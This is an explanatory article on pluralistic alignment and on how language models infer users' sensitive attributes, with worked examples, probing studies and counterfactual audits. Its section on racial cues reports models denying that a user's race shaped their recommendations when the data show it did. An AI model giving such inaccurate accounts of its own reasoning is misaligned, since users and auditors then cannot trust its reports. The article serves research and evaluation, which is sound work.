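# Serving users with differing values without inferring their sensitive attributes

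## What it means to serve differing values without profiling the user

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT disagree about what matters in life, so a good answer for one of them can be a poor answer for another. Pluralistic alignment means training or designing AI systems to serve people with differing values instead of one average preference. One approach is to work out who each user is, since language models can guess a person's religion, income or ethnicity from ordinary text. These are sensitive attributes, which are facts about a person that law or custom protects, including race, religion, health, sexual orientation, political opinion, sex, age and income. Attribute inference means using what a person wrote or did to conclude something about them that they did not state. Privacy and fairness are both reasons to avoid it, so anyone who builds or evaluates an assistant has to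 ask how far it can serve different values without such inference.

Suppose two women, Samira and Helen, each ask the same assistant whether to move a father with dementia into a care home. Samira thinks children have a duty to care for their parents in person. Helen thinks it is most important to protect her father's independence, meaning his say over where he lives and how he spends his day. Neither tells the assistant this. Samira mentions that her father got lost walking home from Friday prayers and that she works nights in a warehouse. Helen mentions that her father keeps trying to drive to the golf club and that the fees would come out of the sale of his second house.

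These details hint at religion, ethnicity and class, but the women included them for practical reasons. A man who gets lost near home may not be safe alone, and a daughter who works nights cannot watch him then. The assistant needs those facts, and it cannot read them without also seeing the hints.

A good answer for Samira might start with what care at home would require and how relatives could share it. One for Helen might start with what her father said he wanted when he could still say it. Much of the content should be the same for both. The danger of leaving a confused man alone does not depend on his daughter's values, and an assistant that played it down to please her would be showing sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

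Nothing in the messages suggests that the hints explain the values, or that one daughter is the dutiful one because she is Muslim. The case would be just as believable with the two sets of details swapped.

### Why one average answer serves some people badly

A language model begins as a program that continues text. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model at this stage receives the start of a sentence about the American president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with loosely related dates and events. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers. Then they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to predict which of two a person will prefer. Reinforcement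 learning then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This preference training is now one stage among several. A newer stage rewards the model for correct results on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics.

Lambert writes that professional workforces supply the comparisons for the most popular models, and that the companies do not publish how they mix human judgements with judgements by other AI models. Each comparison also carries little information. The chosen answer only has to be better than the one shown beside it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the choice does not record the annotator's reasons, how strongly she felt, or whether she was choosing for herself or for the public.

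The trouble for Samira and Helen comes when the reward model has to merge conflicting choices. In the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ converts any number into a probability. Each answer to a given prompt gets one score for everybody, so any disagreement between annotators has to be resolved into that score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to score every answer separately, the scores rank answers exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count would. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

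Suppose 100 annotators rank three answers to the care-home question. Forty put family care at home first, a cautious suggestion to ask the doctor second, and following the father's wishes last. Thirty-five rank them in the reverse order. The remaining 25 put the cautious suggestion first, family care second, and the father's wishes last. These invented figures give the following scores.

| Answer | Annotators who rank it first | Borda score |
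|---|---|---|
| Ask the doctor | 25 | 0.625 |
| Care for him at home | 40 | 0.525 |
| Follow his own wishes | 35 | 0.35 |

The cautious answer scores highest, although three quarters of the annotators would have preferred a different one. Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap, because under strong optimisation a small difference in score changes a large share of the model's answers.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes a simpler loss. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training produces a direct assistant, which suits the other 40% poorly. A user in the minority on formality, detail and style loses on all three. The two accounts are compatible because the larger group's favourite wins when there are two options, but with more than two, an answer that few people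 object to can beat every group's favourite.

Averaging still works well where people largely agree, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, and people largely agree on most of what Samira and Helen need to know about dementia. On the remaining questions, replacing comparisons with a written set of principles, often called a constitution, does not remove the difficulty, because somebody must still choose the principles and decide which takes priority when two conflict.

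### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that preference training treats human variation as noise around an average. They define three ways a model could respect that variation instead.

Overton pluralism means giving every user the same answer, which sets out all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it or nearly everyone agrees on it, and reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive or a significant part of the population supports it. Samira and Helen would both read that some families put care by relatives first and others put the father's own choices first, and what each priority implies for the decision. The cautious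 answer in the table, by contrast, avoids the disagreement. It is difficult to decide which views count as reasonable, because including too many makes weak positions seem more credible than they are, while including too few leaves out views that people sincerely hold.

Under steerable pluralism, a model's answer follows a stated perspective or set of values. Formally, the model receives a question x and an attribute a, and its answer must faithfully reflect a. The attribute may be a value such as family duty, a school of thought, or a group of people, so an assistant can meet the definition by steering its answer by either "the user puts family duty first" or "the user is Muslim." Steering by group is risky, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can reduce people to stereotypes.

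In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If half of a country's adults favoured care at home, half of the model's answers would too. This is useful to a researcher simulating a survey, but Samira asks only once, so she would get an answer that fits her values only by luck.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) keep all three definitions in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, and also ask whether the preferences that set the standard are those of a whole population, a country or region, or a social subgroup. They illustrate the definitions with a city considering more car-free streets. An Overton answer covers the defensible positions, from broad expansion to keeping present access. A distributional answer matches the shares of residents who hold each position. A steerable answer follows a stated condition, which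 in their example is to prioritize access for people with limited mobility. Anyone can ask for that priority, and the assistant can follow it without knowing whether the user is disabled.

The survey also makes the tests stricter. When the condition changes, the model's answer must move towards what people who hold the view think, because a change alone shows only that the model reacts. A long list of views does not prove Overton pluralism, because some of the views may have no support among people.

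Sources disagree about how to classify personalisation, the fitting of answers to one individual. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism, with the user's own values as the condition. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring field because predicting one person's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Their point is sound for someone measuring a population, but the first classification is more useful for an assistant that answers Samira, because it draws attention to the condition and its source. She may have supplied her values or the system may have guessed them, and the definition of steerable pluralism does not distinguish between the two.

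### Inferring, holding, using and storing

Complaints that an assistant "knows" a user's religion can refer to four different things.

If someone asked the model to guess Samira's religion from her message, it would probably guess Islam. That ability doesn't determine what the model does when nobody asks.

The model may also hold the attribute internally. As a model processes a conversation, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations, which can encode information about the user that never appears in the answer. All the information they encode about the user is the user representation. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in an open chat model using linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to read out what they encode. The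 information a probe recovers may not be true of the person. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, stress that the representation concerns who the model takes the user to be. If Samira's father had converted late in life and she had no religion, the model might still represent her as Muslim.

Using the attribute is a further step. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, gave the name implicit personalisation to the case where a model guesses a user's background from cues in the text and changes its answer accordingly, unasked. Their example is the question of what color a football is. The American spelling suggests the answer "brown", while "colour" suggests black and white. An answer that describes both balls needs no guess. To define use exactly, they hold the meaning of the question fixed,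 set the user's background B first to one value and then to another, and compare the distributions of the answers Y:

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

The "do" means that an experimenter sets the background instead of observing it. If the two distributions differ, the background has a causal effect on the answer. The definition allows a model to infer a background and then ignore it when answering. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, makes the same distinction between what someone can read out of a model and what shapes its output, but for simulated survey respondents rather than chat users. *It's How You Ask* (2026) describes a model that encodes the gender suggested by a sign-off name while its answers stay the same.

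Lastly, the system around the model may store the attribute. Many assistants have a memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model later. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, note that a system may never retrieve a stored preference, and that a retrieved record may not change the answer. They call the information that a system assembles for a particular decision its "user model". Chen and colleagues use the same phrase for what the activations encode, so readers have to check which meaning applies.

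The distinctions matter because each problem calls for a different remedy. Deleting every stored record does not stop the model from inferring a user's religion again the next time she mentions Friday prayers. Training the model to decline when she asks "what is my religion?" changes what it tells her, but its advice on care homes may still depend on its guess.

Memory differs from inference. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe two hops. The first extracts facts that the user stated, and the second derives conclusions that she did not. In their example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She has said that she wants leave, but a model can also conclude something about her role at work, her relationship with her manager and her health.

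In Samira's case, the system first infers that her father attends Friday prayers, and then that she is Muslim. To tailor the advice to her values, it would also have to infer that she puts family duty first. Each inference can be wrong independently, and the last applies a generalization about a group to one person. The system's memory may then store summaries and other derived material beside the original records, which can hide the difference between what she said and what the system concluded. If "Muslim" and "works nights" appear in the same list, a reader cannot tell which of the two she said.

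### The apparent dilemma

The worry that an assistant must either profile its users or fail them rests on four premises. Each premise is tested in the section named after it.

1. To answer a question such as the care-home question well, an assistant must know what the user values. ("Answering a user about whom nothing is known")
2. Values go with religion, class, ethnicity and other sensitive attributes, closely enough for the attributes to stand in for the values. ("Estimating how much a person's group reveals about their values")
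3. Users seldom state these attributes, so the assistant must infer them, and it can. ("Measuring what a model infers about a user from text")
4. Inferring such attributes and tailoring answers to them wrongs the user. ("Judging whether tailoring to an inferred identity is a harm" and "Where the law restricts inference and where safety calls for it")

The conclusion is that an assistant has to choose between serving people badly and wronging them.

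Gârbacea defends a strong form of the first premise, that serving users well requires learning each individual's preferences. Overton pluralism is the main reason to doubt it. If one answer can explain both priorities well enough for Samira and Helen each to find her own, the assistant doesn't need to know which of them is asking. Whether users find such an answer as useful as a tailored one is an empirical question.

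Some technical work adopts the second premise as a definition. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) sets the value of an answer to a user equal to the probability that her demographic group would choose it. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it cannot represent a user who disagrees with most of her group. Wu and Bodhwani object that a group label does not explain why a particular person holds a belief, and that people within a group can differ substantially. They would reserve such labels for defining and auditing a population.

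Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The first three show that inferring identity is one way to learn a person's values, but the dilemma also depends on an unstated fifth premise, that it is the only way. "Letting users declare their values" and "Learning a user's preferences from their choices" test that premise. Samira could write "I feel I ought to look after him myself", which is a declared preference, a value or wish that a user states on purpose so that the system will use it. Her choices between earlier answers might also show what she cares about, without the system inferring her religion. Neither route fully avoids the original problem, because a value can itself be a proxy, a permitted piece of information that correlates with a sensitive attribute and so partly reveals it. If family duty is more common among religious people, Samira's sentence is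 weak evidence about her religion, whether or not the system uses it.

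## Measuring what a model infers about a user from text

The third premise of the dilemma holds that users seldom state their sensitive attributes, and that an assistant can infer them. Researchers mainly test the second claim by asking a model to guess, reading its activations with a linear probe, or giving it text that contains no cue and counting how often it names an attribute anyway. Reported accuracy ranges from near-perfect to no better than always guessing the largest group, mostly because the studies used different kinds of text.

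### Asking the model to guess

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) took 520 public Reddit profiles from forums likely to contain personal details and labelled them by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then gave nine models the comments from each profile and asked for three ranked guesses per attribute. GPT-4, the most accurate model, was right 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three. The guesses cost about a hundredth of what human labellers would have charged. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

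Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that deletes places, names, dates, ages and organisations. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%. The tool helped most where the writer had almost stated the attribute, cutting accuracy from 85% to 44%. On the hardest cases, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, because the tool left in clues such as dialect and local customs.

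The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader about attributes that the text did reveal. The researchers labeled the profiles by reading them, and the score covers only the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". It does not measure how often an ordinary person's text reveals such attributes. If the reader and GPT-4 relied on the same stereotype, their agreement would also count as a success.

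Staab and colleagues did not release the real profiles they used, for privacy reasons, so other researchers could not repeat the test. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, built a substitute called SynthPAI. They wrote 300 invented profiles with GPT-4, had language models play these people in 103 discussion threads, and checked the labels on the resulting 7,823 comments by hand. Human readers could barely tell the comments from real ones, and tests on 18 models led to the same overall conclusions as tests on the real profiles. But the researchers instructed the simulated users to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the attributes. SynthPAI is therefore a poor guide to how much people reveal when they write without such instructions, though it is good for comparing models or testing anonymisers.

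Real conversations with assistants look quite different. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, a collection of chats whose 1,500 participants reported their own attributes. They gave Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, one conversation at a time and asked it to choose a category for each attribute. The table compares its scores with GPT-4's on the Reddit profiles. Kimi's figures are F1 scores averaged over all cases, which here are close to the percentage correct.

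| Attribute | GPT-4 on Reddit profiles | Kimi K2.6 on single chats | Always naming the largest group in those chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 97.8 | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 78.3 | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 67.8 | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the last column on only two of the seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. It scored 58.8 against 59.9 on religion and 68.4 against 73.2 on ethnicity. Kimi is much newer than GPT-4, so age does not explain the gap, although the researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save money. A more likely explanation is that most single chats contain no good clue, even though many participants were instructed to discuss their values or a controversial subject, which should have made guessing easier.

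More text helps. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages that a filter had flagged as stating a demographic fact and gave the rest to an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They report F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of "woman" guesses that are right, say) with recall R (the share of women whom the model identifies):

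F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Weighted by group size, the model's average scores were 0.86 on country, 0.76 on gender and 0.51 on age bracket. Always naming the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal on country and gender, but donors averaged roughly a thousand messages each, so 5% can still mean dozens. Some of the clues were also obvious, such as Brazilians writing in Portuguese.

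Zaman and Garimella's data also support the first half of the premise, that users seldom state sensitive attributes. About a third of the 1.24 million donated messages contained personal information, most often about work, study or habits. Only 3% of those messages concerned religion, 1.5% age and 0.3% gender. A model can infer some of these attributes, chiefly from long records or from texts that happen to contain a strong clue, such as Samira's mention of Friday prayers. Most people who ask an assistant about a care home would leave no comparable clue.

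The newest models can identify some users from a single text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the writer of a text without web access or a list of candidates. It named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users and the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 unpublished conference reviews. A model that can name a writer may not need to infer attributes from the text, because it may already have the writer's biography. This works only for people whose writing was plentiful in the training data. Claude Opus 5.5, a related model, identified fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all.

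### Reading the activations

Asking reveals only what a model will put into words, and a model may decline to guess while its activations still encode an attribute. A linear probe gets around the refusal. The researcher runs the model on many conversations whose users' groups are known and saves the activations from one layer, a list of numbers h for each conversation. She then fits a set of weights w and an offset b for each group k, so that the formula

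P(group k | h) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

gives the right group a high probability. The language model itself stays as it was. If the fitted formula also works on conversations that she held back, then that layer encodes something that goes with the attribute. She usually repeats this for every layer.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used probes to test whether stereotypes alone can shift a model's representation of the user. They tested three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) on 13 groups defined by age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. They gathered foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups from social science articles and a bias benchmark, and added neutral items such as bread and watching films. They then used templates to turn the items into 14,000 conversations.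 Each conversation starts with a simulated user's introduction, which may or may not name a group, and then the user asks for advice in six further rounds.

There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users named no group and mentioned neutral items. In the second, they named no group but mentioned items stereotypical of one, such as miso soup for Asian users. In the third, they named a group and mentioned only neutral items. In the fourth, they named one group and then mentioned items stereotypical of another.

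Neplenbroek and colleagues trained the probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for "no information". Chen and colleagues, whose probes the previous section described, had trained theirs on conversations that a language model wrote in the role of people with given attributes. Such conversations are full of the writing model's stereotypes, so a probe may learn the stereotypes along with the attribute. A probe trained only on plain introductions cannot learn stereotypes this way. If it predicts "Asian" after a request about miso soup, the request has moved the activations in the same direction as "I am Asian" would have.

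The effect was large for some groups. In Gemma, the share of conversations in which the probe classified the user as Asian rose from 7.4% with neutral items to 98.8% with stereotypical ones. In Llama, it rose from zero to 24.6%. When the simulated user asked directly about their own race or gender, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more of these inferences. For example, when asked for a story about the user attending a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never named a culture.

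Stating one's identity made the probe readings more accurate, but did not always override stereotypes. Llama's probe readings matched the stated attribute in over 90% of conversations with neutral items. When the items clashed with the stated identity, its probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. For several groups in Gemma, including white and non-binary users, the probe chose the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated one in only 24% to 39%. The researchers could largely correct this by steering the activations back towards the stated group.

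These figures come from small models, templates and largely American stereotypes. The probes' readings also drift in neutral conversations, where the age readings for Llama and Gemma slid towards "child". The researchers therefore compared each stereotyped conversation with neutral ones instead of relying on its reading alone.

Probes do much worse on real conversations. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues trained probes on PRISM and a second collection of real chats, and these mostly beat the baselines, but only by a little. With just two groups of equal size, the best F1 scores were around 70, compared with about 50 for guessing.

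A high score can mislead as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input already predict the attribute, and the ceiling is how well the complete input could predict it. What counts is how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

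A hypothetical probe that scores 0.80, with a floor of 0.75 and a ceiling of 0.95, has achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement over the floor, even though its score looks high. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, using a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. In those cases, the probe may have been detecting the wording more than anything the model had inferred from it.

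Even a probe that scores well above its floor shows only that an attribute can be read from the model's representations. The researcher chose the attribute and fitted the probe's weights, and the fitting will use anything that correlates with the attribute. To advise Helen about her father's driving, a model has to represent the golf club, and a probe could read wealth from that representation even if nothing in the model treats Helen as wealthy.

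### Guessing when there is no cue

Some models name an attribute even when the text gives them no reason to. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, an audit whose name stands for Demographic Attribute Inference from Questions, collected 212 everyday questions on education, finance, health care, hospitality, media and technology. They removed any question with a name, a pronoun or a cultural reference. One that remained asks what to know before going on a cruise. They gave the questions to 18 models and asked each to reason about the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, education and whether he or she lived in a city. Since the questions contain no evidence, the right reply is that one cannot tell. The audit's measure is the response rate, the share of questions for which a model names a group instead:

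response rate = questions with a named group / all questions

GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 almost always named a group for each of the five attributes, while GPT-5 almost never did. Model size made no consistent difference. How often a model guessed could also vary by attribute. Qwen2.5 72B rarely guessed race or gender but assigned an education level to over 95% of the questions.

Most models also tended to guess that the user was male, and nearly all tended to guess that the user was white, urban, well off and well educated. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed male for 157 questions and female for 53. For the cruise question, one model guessed a wealthy white woman, giving as reasons that women plan ahead and that cruises are expensive.

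The researchers in this audit asked the models about the user's identity, so a high response rate shows that a model will guess without evidence when asked, not that it forms a guess while answering an ordinary question about cruises. Adding an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking removed nearly all guesses about gender and race, and most of the remaining guesses concerned education. A low response rate is also ambiguous, because a model that has learned to output "unknown" may still encode the attribute, as the direct questions in *Reading Between the Prompts* showed.

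### Which words act as cues, and whether users notice

If models start by assuming a default user, some words may change that assumption. *What gives you away*, a 2026 forum post by a single author, describes small tests to find out which ones do. The author wrote 48 neutral messages, changed one feature at a time to make 520 pairs, and compared a probe's readings on Llama 3.2 3B before and after each change.

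- A single added emoji flipped the gender reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female.
- Words suggesting luxury, such as "five-star", changed the reading of socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs. Budget words such as "cheapest" did so in 1 of 16.
- More complex grammar raised the education reading. Typos, missing punctuation and all-lowercase writing sometimes lowered it.
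- British instead of American spelling, and "I am" instead of "I'm", had almost no effect on any attribute tested.

Three somewhat larger models gave similar patterns, with effects of different sizes. Because the messages had no real authors, the tests show what changes a probe's readings but not whether those readings are accurate. Some readings are plainly odd. A neutral message read as male with probability 0.94, and adding "as a mum of three" lowered that only to about 0.5. "My husband and I" read as slightly more male than "my wife and I", perhaps because any male word pushes the reading toward male. A reader objected that the male default might come from the probe rather than the model. The author then asked the model directly, and it answered "male" 78% of the time, against 85% for the probe in the same check, so the model seems to account for most of the default but perhaps not all.

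Users often fail to recognize what a model can infer about them from text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short texts from SynthPAI, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes. Participants judged which attributes a model could infer, learned the answer, and then tried to rewrite the text to prevent the inference. They identified the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. Location was the easiest, at 67%, and occupation the hardest, at 21%. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely used them.

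Only 28% of the rewrites worked, even though participants knew by then which attribute to hide. ChatGPT succeeded half the time on the same task. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced words with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer. Most people paraphrased, which tends to keep the clue. One participant shortened a sentence about an MBA but left "MBA" in it, while another replaced "MBA" with "my degree" and succeeded. In a sample of 124 rewrites, chosen to contain similar numbers of successes and failures, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, deleting the clue 63%, replacing it with something more general 67%, and adding ambiguity 71%. Because of how the sample was chosen, the ranking of these strategies is more informative than the percentages.

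A builder therefore cannot assume that users who mention something have accepted what a model could infer from it, or that those who care about privacy will edit their messages well enough to prevent such inferences. Editing can also make the advice less useful. Samira could leave out Friday prayers without losing much, but if she left out her night shifts, the advice would not account for the hours when nobody can watch her father.

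### What a tester should record

Testers should separate what users stated from what the model had to infer before scoring its guesses. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports a mean of nine attributes per conversation in 240 synthetic chats. When age, sex or marital status came up, the text tended to state it outright, so the count includes many attributes that required no inference.

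Accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate, the score a model would get by always guessing the largest group. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 study posted on a forum, tested GPT-3.5 on about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles. The model was right about gender 86% of the time, well above the base rate of 50%. It was right about sexual orientation 67% of the time, but it would have scored 93% by always guessing that the writer was straight.

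Confidence needs a separate record, because a system that acts on its guesses will act most firmly on the ones it is surest of. The forum study used the Brier score, which compares the probability pₖ that the model gives each group with the truth yₖ (1 for the right group, 0 for the others) and averages the result over all writers:

Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. With two groups, a model that is 90% sure and right scores 0.02, and one that is 90% sure and wrong scores 1.62. On sexual orientation, GPT-3.5 scored 0.42, worse than the 0.29 that comes from using each group's share of the population as its probability. After the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities to match how often it was right, its score improved to 0.18, so its guesses had contained some information but it had been far too sure of them.

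The confidence a model states in words is even less reliable. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. She chose answers that ran against stereotype, and the teenager's was the most formal. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right while stating 67% confidence on average. DeepSeek V4 got 23% right, below the one third expected by chance, while stating 88%. Five of the six models were not right more often when they stated higher confidence. When Lee asked for the teenager's age without offering the three options, Claude Fable 5 came close only 26% of the time. Three texts are too few to show how common such errors are, but testers should record how they asked the question, since its form can change the result.

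Evaluations should report errors by group, since a good average can hide a group the model never recognises. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed people's race from their posts with 79% accuracy, exactly the share of white people in the sample. It recognised 96% of the white authors and did little better than chance on everyone else. Zaman and Garimella found a similar pattern in the ChatGPT histories they studied. Llama identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain. In its written reasons, it associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and current interests with young people.

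The most useful record is a table for each attribute that compares users' descriptions of themselves with the model's guesses, with a separate column for refusals. It shows which users the model gets wrong and what it guesses instead, so an error such as taking a woman engineer for a man is visible even when the overall score is high.

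## Testing whether the inference changes the answer

A model that can guess Samira's religion may still give her the same advice it would give anyone else. To find out, a tester changes only the cue to the user's identity and compares the answers. For example, the tester might send Samira's message fifty times as written and fifty times with "Friday prayers" changed to "Sunday Mass". If the advice differs more between the two versions than between repeats of the same version, the cue has affected the answer.

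### Changing the cue and nothing else

Jin and colleagues, who named implicit personalisation, describe this test with a causal model. A prompt x conveys a meaning s, which is what the user wants to know, and it may also lead the model to infer a background b. Both can affect the answer y:

x → s → y

x → b → y

Implicit personalisation is the effect that runs through b, and the direct way to test for it would be to set b inside the model. Jin and colleagues considered this out of reach in 2024, because nobody could reliably locate the inferred background in a large model. Steering the activations, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did, comes close in small open models, but outsiders have no access to the activations of ChatGPT or Gemini. Jin and colleagues therefore propose an indirect intervention, which changes the background by changing the text:

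1. Choose two backgrounds, such as American and British English speakers.
2. Take a prompt written as someone from one group would write it.
3. Rewrite it in the style of the other group without changing its meaning.
4. Collect the model's answer to each version.
5. Repeat with many prompts to get many pairs of answers.

If the answers are numbers, such as suggested salaries, the tester subtracts one from the other in each pair and averages the differences. If the background had no effect, a difference of any given size would be as likely to be positive as negative. A program therefore flips the signs of the differences at random, thousands of times, and counts how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the original.

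If the answers are free text, she scores their similarity from 0 to 1 and tests whether the median score is below a threshold chosen in advance. If the median is exactly at the threshold, each score is as likely to fall below it as above. With 20 pairs of answers, 15 or more scores below the threshold would then occur by chance about 2% of the time. Comparing several groups makes a false positive more likely, so Jin and colleagues divide the usual 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons. Four groups make six pairs of groups, so the cut-off for each comparison is about 0.8%.

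The threshold matters because chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time. A sensible tester would set it by running unchanged prompts twice and measuring how similar the two answers are. Otherwise she may mistake ordinary randomness for personalisation.

Keeping the meaning fixed is harder. Changing "Friday prayers" to "Sunday Mass" leaves Samira's practical problem as it was, but replacing her night shifts with Helen's golf club would alter it, so good advice should change too. Even the prayers carry some practical information, since a mosque might have volunteers who could sit with him. A different answer therefore doesn't prove that the model acted on a guess about identity. The tester still has to read the answers and judge whether the facts alone justify the difference.

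### Recommendations after a racial cue

The controlled studies in this and the next two subsections used models from 2024 or earlier, which their makers have since replaced. The studies' rates are out of date, but their designs are still useful.

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven models about 120,000 synthetic requests for recommendations, either of universities to apply to or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests gave no hint of the user's race. Others used the grammar of a dialect, mentioned something associated with a racial group, or stated the race outright, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". The researchers also varied budgets, test scores and preferences, so that assumptions about class or ability would matter less. They used government statistics to calculate the share of people in each recommended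 place who belonged to the user's racial group.

When users stated their race, the recommendations changed a lot. Mentioning something associated with a race, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little. Recommendations for white users hardly changed, however they revealed their race, because the models' default suggestions already resembled the ones white users received. So when a test shows no effect for a group, the default may already suit that group.

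The reasons given for the recommendations also varied. Even when only the dialect differed, Black applicants read more about part-time work and Hispanic applicants read more about lenient admissions, although all had described the same worry about cost and similar scores. A tester who compared only the recommended universities would miss this.

After each set of recommendations, the researchers asked the model whether the user's race had influenced them. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods suggested to Black users, grouped by the model's answer.

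| Model | Said race played a part | Did not say so | Request contained no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5 | 12.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8 | 17.8 | 11.3 |

If the denials had been accurate, the last two columns would match. Kantharuban and colleagues report such gaps for every model, though some were negligible. For universities, GPT-4o mini's figures for Black users were 11.18% and 11.17%. The models nearly always acknowledged race when a user who was not white had stated it, but at most 7.7% of the time when the user had only hinted at it, so people who revealed their race without meaning to were the least likely to learn that it had affected the answer.

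Since these are averages, many individual denials may have been true. But a model's reply about its reasons is also generated text, not a record of what produced the recommendations, so an auditor should compare answers instead of asking the model.

### Swapping the name on real requests

Invented requests may not resemble what people ask. The OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) started from 1.1 million real first messages to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory or in custom instructions, a profile the user writes, so the researchers could resend the same message as if it came from Ashley or from Anthony. They used names associated with two genders and four racial groups, and sorted the messages into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or recommending a restaurant.

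Another model, GPT-4o, compared the paired answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. When the researchers labeled which answer had gone to whom, it classified nearly any difference as harmful, even after they swapped the labels. They therefore hid the labels and had GPT-4o infer which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

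Chance can also produce a stereotyped pair. Suppose someone asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the model picks each meaning half the time whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse. So the study subtracts one rate from the other:

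net rate = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

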